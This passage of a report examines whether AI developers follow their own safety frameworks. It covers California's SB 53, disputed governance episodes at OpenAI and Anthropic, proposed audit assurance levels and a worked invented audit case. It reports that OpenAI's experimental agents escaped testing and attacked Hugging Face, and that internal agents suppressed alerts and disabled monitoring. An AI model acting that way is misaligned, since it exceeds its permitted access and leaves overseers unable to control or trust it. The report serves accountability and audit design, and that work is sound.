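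Some of the report's contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in how the law turns out. One writer joined Anthropic, an adviser joined OpenAI, and another writer joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. The report discloses these moves, and its conclusion that verification needs strengthening would not obviously suit an AI company.

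At present, SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. It doesn't require regular outside audits, so the state gets its information mainly from the companies' own published reports, incident reports and summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Illinois' audits may provide more independent evidence from 2028 if the auditors examine decisions as well as files.

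Until then, staff are the main source of information that the company doesn't control. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Suppose the invented company were subject to SB 53 and its framework barred the training lead from directing safety tests. A tester who told the attorney general that the lead was still directing them would be reporting a possible violation, and the company could not lawfully punish him for doing so. If the framework had never mentioned the lead's role, the tester would find it much harder to explain which rule anyone had broken.

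## Where AI companies' practice is said to depart from their frameworks

Critics have publicly accused several AI developers of departing from their own safety rules. In some cases, they allege that people bypassed a safety body or broke a policy. In others, the company openly changed a committee, a reporting line or the wording of a rule, and the dispute is about whether the rule still serves its purpose. Most of the serious cases concern OpenAI, which may be partly because outsiders have learned so much about it.

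### A safety board passed over

OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021. According to Microsoft, a model that crossed certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or its deployment in other products. Microsoft said the two companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, citing a New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft denied the story, then confirmed it. Windows Central, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a member of OpenAI's own board of directors learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting.

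Two other accounts concern what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues about approvals. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a board meeting in the winter of 2022. Altman reportedly told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

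The other account comes from Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, who gave sworn evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports her testimony that Altman once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, presumably the same board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her describing her wider concern as Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

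OpenAI's public response addressed whether the directors were justified in firing Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board afterwards. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, they said a review by the law firm WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace him. That finding could be true even if all three episodes happened as described.

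If OpenAI advised against the India test, then Microsoft bypassed the safety board, and the complaint against Altman is that he didn't tell his own directors. In the other two episodes, critics allege that he misdescribed other people's decisions. The India test is the best supported of the three because Microsoft confirmed it. Toner had voted to fire Altman, and Murati now runs a rival company, so both have some interest in how people see him, but Murati testified under penalty of perjury.

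An organisation chart would have shown the joint board in its proper place. The board's files might also have looked fine, because a model that skipped the review would have left no file there. An auditor would have had to use Microsoft's and OpenAI's systems to list every occasion on which outsiders first used a new model, then look for an approval to match each one. The dispute over the three enhancements is simpler, since a record of the board's approvals would settle it without interviews.

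### Altman leaves the safety committee

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and could override their recommendations on releasing a model, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a summary of the framework. The board of directors could overrule the chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) confirms that the board could hold back a model even if management had deemed it safe.

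In May 2024, OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on risks, GZERO Media reported. Chief executive Sam Altman was a member, so he was helping to advise the board that was supposed to check his decisions. He left the committee that September but remained chief executive. Fortune (2024) reported that Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The committee also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company addressed its concerns. OpenAI presented the changes as part of improving how it releases safe models.

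This was a real change in formal power. Altman lost his seat on the committee, which had previously only made recommendations and could now block action. Its new membership list would have shown both his departure and the independent chair.

The committee still depended on Altman in ways the list would not have shown. Under the framework then in force, he continued to appoint the advisory group that reviewed the test results, and he normally made the first decision on a release. He also kept his seat on the board of directors. A committee that hears about a model mainly through people the chief executive appointed may reach the same conclusions as him even when he is absent.

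None of this is evidence that Altman directed the committee after he left it. Nobody quoted in these reports claims that he did, and a chief executive can't avoid dealing with a committee that supervises his company's launches. His position therefore differs from that of the reassigned lead, whose company promised that she would not direct the tests at all. An auditor could check whether Altman's departure mattered by comparing who set the committee's agenda before and after September 2024, whether its members could question the testers without executives present, and what evidence it asked for.

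### Safety and research under one executive

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI moved its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Heidecke's work had included the evaluations for dangerous capabilities. The reorganisation was the second in less than two years to put OpenAI's safety organisation under a research lead.

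There is a serious argument for integrating safety testing with research. Testers who work closely with researchers can see a model during training, when problems are easier to fix. They are also more likely to know about a new training method and how it might make their test results misleading. A separate safety team may get the model a week before launch, with little computing time and nobody willing to explain the model to them. An executive responsible for both research and safety also can't blame the other department for a bad model.

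The drawback of the merger is that one executive, Glaese, has to settle every conflict between safety and research. If a test needs another two weeks and the research schedule allows three days, she is now responsible for both the test and the schedule. She also has some say, at least indirectly, over the careers of people whose results could delay her researchers. The EU Code gives the example of a risk executive with no responsibility for research, which is meant to prevent this kind of conflict. But OpenAI could give that oversight role to someone else, so the merger doesn't by itself show that the company has breached the Code.

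In the reassigned-lead example, the chart shows a separation that does not exist in practice. OpenAI's chart, by contrast, would openly show that safety and research now both report to Glaese. An auditor checking the chart would therefore detect the risk to the testers' independence, but couldn't establish that they had lost any. A tester with a fearless manager might be more independent than one on a nominally separate team that depends on research for its computers.

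Disagreements would again provide better evidence. An auditor could compare how many of the evaluations that threatened a schedule the testers completed as planned in the six months before the merger and in the six months after. She should also check whether the testers can take a concern to the Safety Advisory Group without going through Glaese.

The merger is a poor explanation for OpenAI's worst known safety failure, its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack began on 11 July, the day after Wired published its report, but the decisions behind those tests must have come earlier.

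### Rules reworded or read narrowly

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, including its security standard against the theft of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The revised standard excluded thefts by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. On 22 May, Anthropic released its next major model, Claude Opus 4, and announced that it was applying the revised standard.

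Anthropic treated the change as minor and called the excluded employees "sophisticated insiders". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that it might not be minor, because outsiders did not know how many employees had such access or what counted as a system that processes weights. Anthropic also said it was applying the higher standard to Opus 4 as a precaution and had not established that the model needed it.

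It is difficult to stop theft by people who need the weights for their work, so narrowing the promise may have been the honest choice. But Anthropic made the change eight days before the release, which raises the question of whether it wrote the standard to fit its existing security. An auditor who compared that security with the policy in force on 22 May could have found full compliance, whatever the reason for the change.

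The version history and the dates are public, so a document check would have revealed the change. To find out why Anthropic made it, an auditor would need internal assessments of the company's security from that spring. If Anthropic had already met the old standard, the revision mostly clarified the text. If its security team had reported that the company fell short of the old standard, and the revision removed that shortfall only by changing the text, the company would have complied by lowering the standard.

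In February 2026, OpenAI faced a dispute over how to read its Preparedness Framework. It had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework then required safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken its new duty under SB 53 to follow its published framework.

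OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It took the wording to require the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

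OpenAI's reading has some basis, because a model that can't act for long without supervision has fewer chances to cause harm on its own. But the company interpreted its own promise when it already had a model that might have broken that promise, and the evidence that the model met the narrower condition came largely from its own staff. No court has ruled which reading is right.

An auditor could have learned what the two sides disagreed about from the framework and the published safety report, but not from an organisation chart. She could then have asked for evidence of how OpenAI understood the clause before February. Drafts from 2025, staff training slides or plans for earlier models might show that everyone had always read it narrowly. If the narrow reading first appeared in the week of the release, she would have good reason to doubt that reading.

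### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models.

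The state doesn't name a policy in its allegation, so the rule in question is hard to identify. In the same passage, the state refers to OpenAI's public assurances that the company monitored its models closely and tested them in *sandboxes*, computing environments isolated from the internet. The policies therefore probably concern monitoring and isolation, but they may not be part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow.

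The basic facts of the attack are largely undisputed. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. California says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out.

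The most useful evidence so far is OpenAI's acknowledgment, reported in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This supports the claim that practice fell short of what people inside the company thought necessary, but it doesn't prove a breach of policy, because researchers can consider something important before it becomes a rule.

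The state also alleges that OpenAI has been hiding the scale of the problem. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The two figures might be based on different definitions, or OpenAI might still have been investigating the undisclosed incidents. An auditor with both lists could quickly find out whether those incidents were trivial.

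OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. The state's complaint says the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), he lists what OpenAI has done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

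That last point has some support, since NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But the point doesn't answer the allegation about OpenAI's own policies, because a company can break its own rules even when its competitors have had similar incidents.

The case has barely started. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covers a newsletter that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, published six days after suing, and mentions no further filing from either side. Bonta's two claims are that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. Neither is directly under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices in general and so could include breaches of other laws.

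A document check before July would probably have reassured an auditor. OpenAI had given written assurances about monitoring, and California's conditions for the company's 2025 restructuring called for a committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico, notes that Bonta himself signed the agreement that set those conditions. The auditor could have confirmed that the committee existed without learning whether anyone was monitoring the agents on a given night.

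She would have learned more by picking several test runs and asking which monitors were on, who received the alerts and what they did next. Even then, the logs might have been incomplete. According to the Associated Press's summary of the state's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A log without alerts could therefore mean that an agent had behaved well or that it had suppressed the alerts or disabled the monitoring.

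OpenAI faced an earlier and milder dispute of this kind over GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. Some employees complained that the company had rushed the model's safety tests to meet the launch date. An OpenAI representative gave a different account in the Sun Journal. He said he had expected the timing to be tight, so in April he agreed with the company's leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. By his account, the team also rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

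A document check would have shown that the tests took place before the launch, which neither side disputes. The fallback plan is better evidence because it suggests that leaders were prepared for a bad result. An auditor could check whether anyone wrote the plan down in April and whether the testers knew about it. A tester who didn't know the company had another version ready might still have felt that a bad result would ruin the launch.

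Some critics think even perfect compliance would not be enough. Four days before California filed its complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by arguing that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't understand. This accuses the companies of means–ends decoupling, which an audit of compliance with the frameworks would not detect.

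### Lapses that anyone could see

Outsiders can detect some failures without an insider's help. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a *model card* until mid-April. A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google and other developers had promised the US government in 2023 that they would publish such information for significant new models. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental, and said it had already tested the model for safety.

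xAI missed a deadline that it had set itself. In February 2025, it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the date had passed, and xAI published the framework in August.

Checking publication dates would have revealed both delays, and an organisation chart would have been no help in finding them. The only real dispute was whether labelling the model "experimental" excused Google, since people outside the company were already using it.

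These lapses are easy to prove, but they are weak evidence about safety. If Google completed its tests before March, it did the important work and was late with the paperwork. xAI's delay may have mattered less than the content of the text it published in August, which replaced several firm promises with weaker ones. Publishing that text in May would have met the deadline but still weakened the promises.

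Late documents can still cause harm, because without a model card outsiders can't question the tests while people are starting to use the model. Repeated delays may also be a sign that safety staff lack time or influence, but slow legal review could explain them just as easily, so an auditor should ask why a date was missed.

### What the public record can show

The public can easily check dates and published wording, but it learns what companies do in practice mainly from former staff, leaks, lawsuits and what the companies choose to disclose, and each of these sources has its own weakness.

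| Source | Example | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have left | Toner's account of the missing approvals | Conversations and pressure that left no document | Many left because of a disagreement, and some now work for competitors |
| Leaked documents | The internal memos behind The New Yorker's investigation | What people wrote at the time | Whoever leaked them chose which to leak |
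| Lawsuits | Murati's deposition; California's complaint | Sworn evidence and internal records | Each side selects what helps its case |
| Company disclosures | The 27 incidents that OpenAI made public | Details that only the company has | The company decides what to count and publish |

Former staff are often the only witnesses to informal influence, so dismissing them as disgruntled would discard much of the best evidence. As a director, Toner was in a position to learn what the safety board had approved. She also told an interviewer that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune (2024) about the allegation. An outsider can't easily tell how much of her account reflects inside knowledge and how much reflects her grievance.

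Specific claims are more useful than general ones because others can check them. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was well placed to judge, but an auditor couldn't test that statement directly. A single document could disprove Toner's claim about one approval instead of three, so her claim deserves more weight if OpenAI has the records and does not produce them.

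People who stay at a company speak publicly much less than those who leave, whether they are content or afraid. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. California now alleges that the company has discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If so, the public record probably omits some serious problems, along with the experience of staff who thought the rules worked well.

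Much more is also publicly known about some companies than about others. OpenAI has been through a boardroom revolt, a trial brought by a co-founder and a state investigation, each of which released information that would normally stay private. Suppose two companies each break their own policies ten times. At the first, which is in the middle of a lawsuit, each breach has a 50% chance of becoming public. At the second, the chance is 5%. The first company will have about five public breaches on average, while the second has a 60% chance of having none. A reader who compared their public breaches would probably think the second company much safer, even though both broke their policies equally often.

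Voluntary disclosure causes a similar distortion. A company that searches its logs for runaway agents and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. If customers and regulators punish the first company based only on the number of incidents it reports, its managers will learn to search less carefully. Customers and regulators should find out how thoroughly each company searched before comparing the results.

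The public record can therefore show that particular events happened, such as the unapproved test in India, but not how often such events happen. It is also often out of date. In 2026, Murati gave sworn testimony about Altman's conduct years earlier, and OpenAI had since changed its framework and its committees. Her testimony is evidence of how the company worked at the time of the events and a reason to check whether it still works that way.

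California's lawsuit could produce better evidence than any of these sources has. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, could lead to a fuller account of what happened. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. But Myrow notes that a settlement before trial could keep much of this out of public view. OpenAI might then agree to better safeguards without the public learning which internal policies it had allegedly broken.

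## Auditing an AI developer for who really decides

Outsiders mostly learn how an AI company makes decisions when someone leaves, sues or leaks information. An auditor with access to the company's files and staff could investigate this directly. Her findings will depend on how much access she has and whether she uses it to study people as well as models.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. As in ordinary auditing, a higher level needs more time and access. Much of the scheme concerns models and computers, but the table covers only the parts that concern people and decisions.

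| Level | Evidence about people and decisions | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Organisation chart, written representations, interviews with key staff about reporting lines | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Release checklists, escalation logs and decision records; interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | That the areas she sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving her | $1 million or more |
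| AAL-3 | Any process or decision, interviews with all relevant staff, continuous access to internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Several independently chosen audit teams, interviews at short notice, rewards for whistleblowers | Very little | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit would probably repeat the mistake made in the original audit of the reassigned lead, because the auditor would ask key staff about the reporting lines and they would describe the organisation chart. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit at this level can't detect a gap between a company's documents and its practice. At AAL-2, the auditor interviews staff to learn how they make decisions "in practice vs. policy", and the functional test needs that information.

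The two highest levels address deliberate deception, but only AAL-4 is meant to rule it out. At AAL-3, an auditor should detect most concealment, though a very elaborate scheme might still succeed. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but suggest that with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

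The obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4 seem to be mostly technical, such as proving that a company has declared every large training run. Interviewing anyone relevant and reading internal messages don't require new science. If the company allowed it, an auditor could therefore examine its people at a higher assurance level than its models.

The timetable and costs are rough guesses, and several of the paper's 48 contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain work from the proposal. Neither point makes the levels wrong, and the paper is unusually frank about what a cheap audit would miss, even though this could make such audits harder to sell.

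A level doesn't settle how to design an audit. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) covers a narrower exercise, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The paper discusses who should conduct the review, what information the reviewers should use, how they should assess compliance, what they should publish, how the findings should affect development and release, and when the review should happen. For each question, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

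A company could be ambitious on one question and minimalist on another. It might hire a respected reviewer and publish the whole report, but show the reviewer only documents. That reviewer would still pass the company in the reassigned-lead example, so the choices about information and assessment matter most in an audit of who decides.

### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can accurately describe what it examined and still be wrong about the company. They call this an *abstraction error*, which means treating a partial or simplified picture as enough to judge the whole. Auditors are prone to it because they tend to examine whatever is easiest to read, which may not be where the risk is.

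They describe four ways this can happen, all involving AI systems and their security. The last column adds a rough equivalent for people to each.

| Error | With AI systems | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The auditor checks the flagship product and misses a riskier internal model | The auditor checks a release that the training lead stayed out of and misses the ones she steered |
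| Configuration drift | Someone changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit | The company reorganises its teams after the audit |
| Safe parts, unsafe whole | A model that is safe in a chat causes harm when it can use tools | The lead may explain results and may suggest changes, and together these let her run the tests |
| Boundary mismatch | The public product is secure but the stored model is not | The testers are independent but someone else rewrites their results for the board |

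To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the models and systems, the computing hardware, and the *governance* together. Governance includes who is responsible for what and how the company makes decisions. They point out that an auditor who knows who wrote a document, and what incentives the writer had, can better judge how far to trust it. Auditing who decides is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about the models, since most evidence about the models comes from the people who test them.

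### The reassigned lead, audited

In a fuller version of the invented case, the memo removing the training lead's authority took effect on 1 February, and the company released the model on 1 June. The auditor applies the rewritten criterion, starting with the bright-line rule. She finds that the lead has lost her permissions, left the promotions panel and no longer allocates the testers' computing time, so the company passes that part. The result then depends on whether the testers were accustomed to act on the lead's directions.

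The test system's history shows 46 changes to the safety tests over the four months. The auditor traces all eight changes from the last three weeks, when a delay would have cost the most, and ten of the other 38, chosen at random. She also traces the final edits to the risk report, because the chief executive relied on it to approve the release.

One of the eight changes concerns a test in which the model tries to break into a practice computer network. The plan called for 200 attempts at each task, but the testers stopped after 40. The auditor compares four sets of records:

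1. **Test history.** Ana, one of the testers, changed the number of attempts on 12 May. The head of testing approved the change two days later, when the shorter test had already finished.
2. **Computing time.** The testers had asked for enough machines for 200 attempts and received them. On 13 May, the unused machines went to the training team.
3. **Code approvals.** In the same week, an engineer on the training team approved a change to the way the test was scored, so that fewer partial break-ins counted. Any senior engineer at the company may approve such changes.
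4. **Risk report.** A draft from 20 May warned that the test was too short to rule out success on the hardest tasks. The training lead commented on that sentence, and an hour later the head of testing replaced it with "The model did not break into the network."

The records suggest that the training lead was involved, but they don't show what she intended or whether she was right. The auditor then interviews the testers. Ana says that Ben told her 40 attempts would be plenty. Ben shows the auditor a message in which the lead wrote, "I'd stop at 40, the results are flat." The head of testing did not make the choice himself, though he says, perhaps rightly, that he would have made the same one.

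The lead then sees the evidence and replies that the results had stopped changing after 40 attempts, that the scoring code had counted some break-ins twice, and that the draft report wrongly implied the testers had skipped the hardest tasks. The auditor checks all three claims. The double counting was real, so the scoring change was a proper correction. The results had stopped changing on the easy tasks but not on the hardest ones. The testers had run the hardest tasks, but only 40 times each, so the original warning was badly worded but justified.

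The auditor traces five of the eight late changes to suggestions from the lead. Two of the five, including the scoring change, corrected real faults. She finds no adequate technical reason for the other three, and the head of testing approved each of those only afterwards. None of the ten earlier changes she traced came from the lead, but that doesn't rule out the lead's influence on the 28 changes she didn't trace.

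Tracing only the changes that the testers made would overstate the lead's power, because the auditor would miss any suggestions they did not adopt. To correct this bias, the auditor searches the team's messages for such suggestions. She finds two from the lead, both about how to draw the charts. The testers had followed the lead every time she suggested changing a test.

Before she began, the auditor wrote down that several unexplained changes in one important area, with no example of a refusal, would count as habitual direction. Another auditor might have set a higher bar. A reader can judge for herself if the finding includes the numbers:

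In the three weeks before release, testers made eight changes to the safety tests, five of them suggested by the training lead. Two of those five corrected faults. We found no adequate technical reason for the other three, which the head of testing approved only after they were made. We found no case in which testers rejected the training lead's advice about how to run a test. A warning about one test's limits was also removed from the risk report after she commented on it. We conclude that the company did not prevent the training lead from directing safety tests during this period. We found no such pattern in a small sample of earlier changes.

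The lead may have sincerely thought that 40 attempts were enough, and the finding doesn't imply that she hid anything. The problem is also fairly easy to fix. The company could require the head of testing's approval before changes take effect, and could stop the training team from approving the testers' code.

### What each level would catch

At AAL-1, the auditor would see the chart, the memo and a signed statement, and would probably interview the head of testing about who reports to whom. She would pass the company unless the memo was missing.

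An AAL-2 audit could produce the finding above, but only if the auditor chose the right decisions to trace. If she had picked ten of the 46 changes at random and traced nothing else, she would have had a 53% chance of including at least one of the three unexplained changes. She would also have relied on Ben to keep the message and show it to her.

Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-3 auditor to review major decisions as they happen, so she could have asked in May why the test stopped early, and the testers could have run the other 160 attempts before the release. An AAL-2 auditor might report the same facts in September, after the public had been using the model for three months.

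AAL-4 would matter if the company had deleted Ben's message and coached the testers. But its strongest tools, such as records that reveal tampering, are better at proving what computers did than who persuaded whom. If the lead made her suggestion over lunch, there would be no computer record of it. To detect informal influence, even an AAL-4 auditor would need someone willing to talk, which is presumably why the level includes short-notice interviews and rewards for whistleblowers.

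### When the lead instructs an AI agent

Ana and Ben are people, but a developer could give much of their work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The following discussion of how that would change an audit is reasoning, not an account of actual audits.

Suppose the testers use an AI agent to write test questions, run them and score the answers, and the agent follows a file of standing instructions. A training lead who can edit that file can make the agent skip the slow tasks without speaking to a tester. The testers could then truthfully tell the auditor that the lead had never instructed them.

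The auditor should therefore ask who can edit the agent's instructions, who can start or stop it, and whose approval it needs before changing code. She should also get the history of the instruction file and the log of people's requests to the agent. If a test system records only that the agent changed a setting, she has to trace the change back to whoever asked for it.

Permissions matter more with agents than with people. A human tester can argue with the lead, delay her request or report her, but an agent will probably follow instructions from anyone the system allows to instruct it. Permission to instruct the agent is therefore close to control over the testing. The functional test should treat an instruction to an agent doing the testers' work as an instruction to the testers.

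Agents can also produce more records than an auditor can read. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, and one from another research group investigated the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Auditors who use agents should therefore check the original entries, preferably in logs that the audited agents could not alter, since some of OpenAI's agents had reportedly been able to disable its monitoring.

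### What OpenAI has let evaluators examine

Today, anyone's ability to do such an audit depends mostly on what the companies allow. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same level of access as its employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors.

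The four firms in OpenAI's safety agreement are all credible choices, and each has a different task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that starts in December. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* covers the other two.

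| Assessor | Subject | Does it cover who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | No |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers | No |
| METR | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward); a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, is not yet final | No, though the second study could show how well OpenAI watches its models |
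| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Not yet |

The possible exception is a follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027. According to OpenAI's post, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it would include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. An auditor with that information could ask who made those decisions. But an explanation of how results are meant to inform a release only describes policy, so the auditor would still have to trace some actual releases.

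thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That seems right on the published terms. Apollo's access to code, training data and intermediate models resembles AAL-2 in places. But nothing in the public descriptions promises any assessor the escalation logs or decision records that an AAL-2 auditor would need. The assessors might notice a governance problem while studying something else, but they aren't there to look for one.

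Before the agreement, the assessors argued in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a company's own procedures and habits, such as how it reacts when a model does something worrying, can matter as much to safety as the model does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that an embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on actual decisions. Someone would have to trace those decisions to learn how much influence the findings had.

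RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers employee-level access, but mentions this only in passing and does not give the terms. Even with full access, METR would not be auditing governance unless its task included examining who makes decisions, such as the decision to stop a test.

### Talking to staff

OpenAI's terms limit assessors' contact with staff, which is a bigger problem for an audit of informal influence than for a test of a model. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only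 two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

In the invented case, these terms might have hidden the important evidence from the auditor. The company could have approved the head of testing for interview and left out Ben, and the auditor would not have read the lead's message. If Ben had approached the auditor himself, his employer would have known before he could explain why. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carries, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but this helps only if they know whom to ask for.

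The terms quoted by thezvi also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair reason for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken, and an auditor should look for support anyway. But if OpenAI's confirmation is the only support, Apollo can publish a tester's account only as a management representation. Apollo does have the right to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and to explain how that limits its conclusions.

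Transluce has similar rights. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on each request for further access, and may ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version of the report. The list of refusals may be the most useful part for readers interested in governance. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors do.

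Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI responds to such criticism by saying that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The company voluntarily accepted four critical organisations at once, so the November terms could be a sensible first step, though they fall well short of what Altman promised. If the terms for the 2027 projects are no broader, it will be harder to call the November terms a first step.

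### The October dismissals

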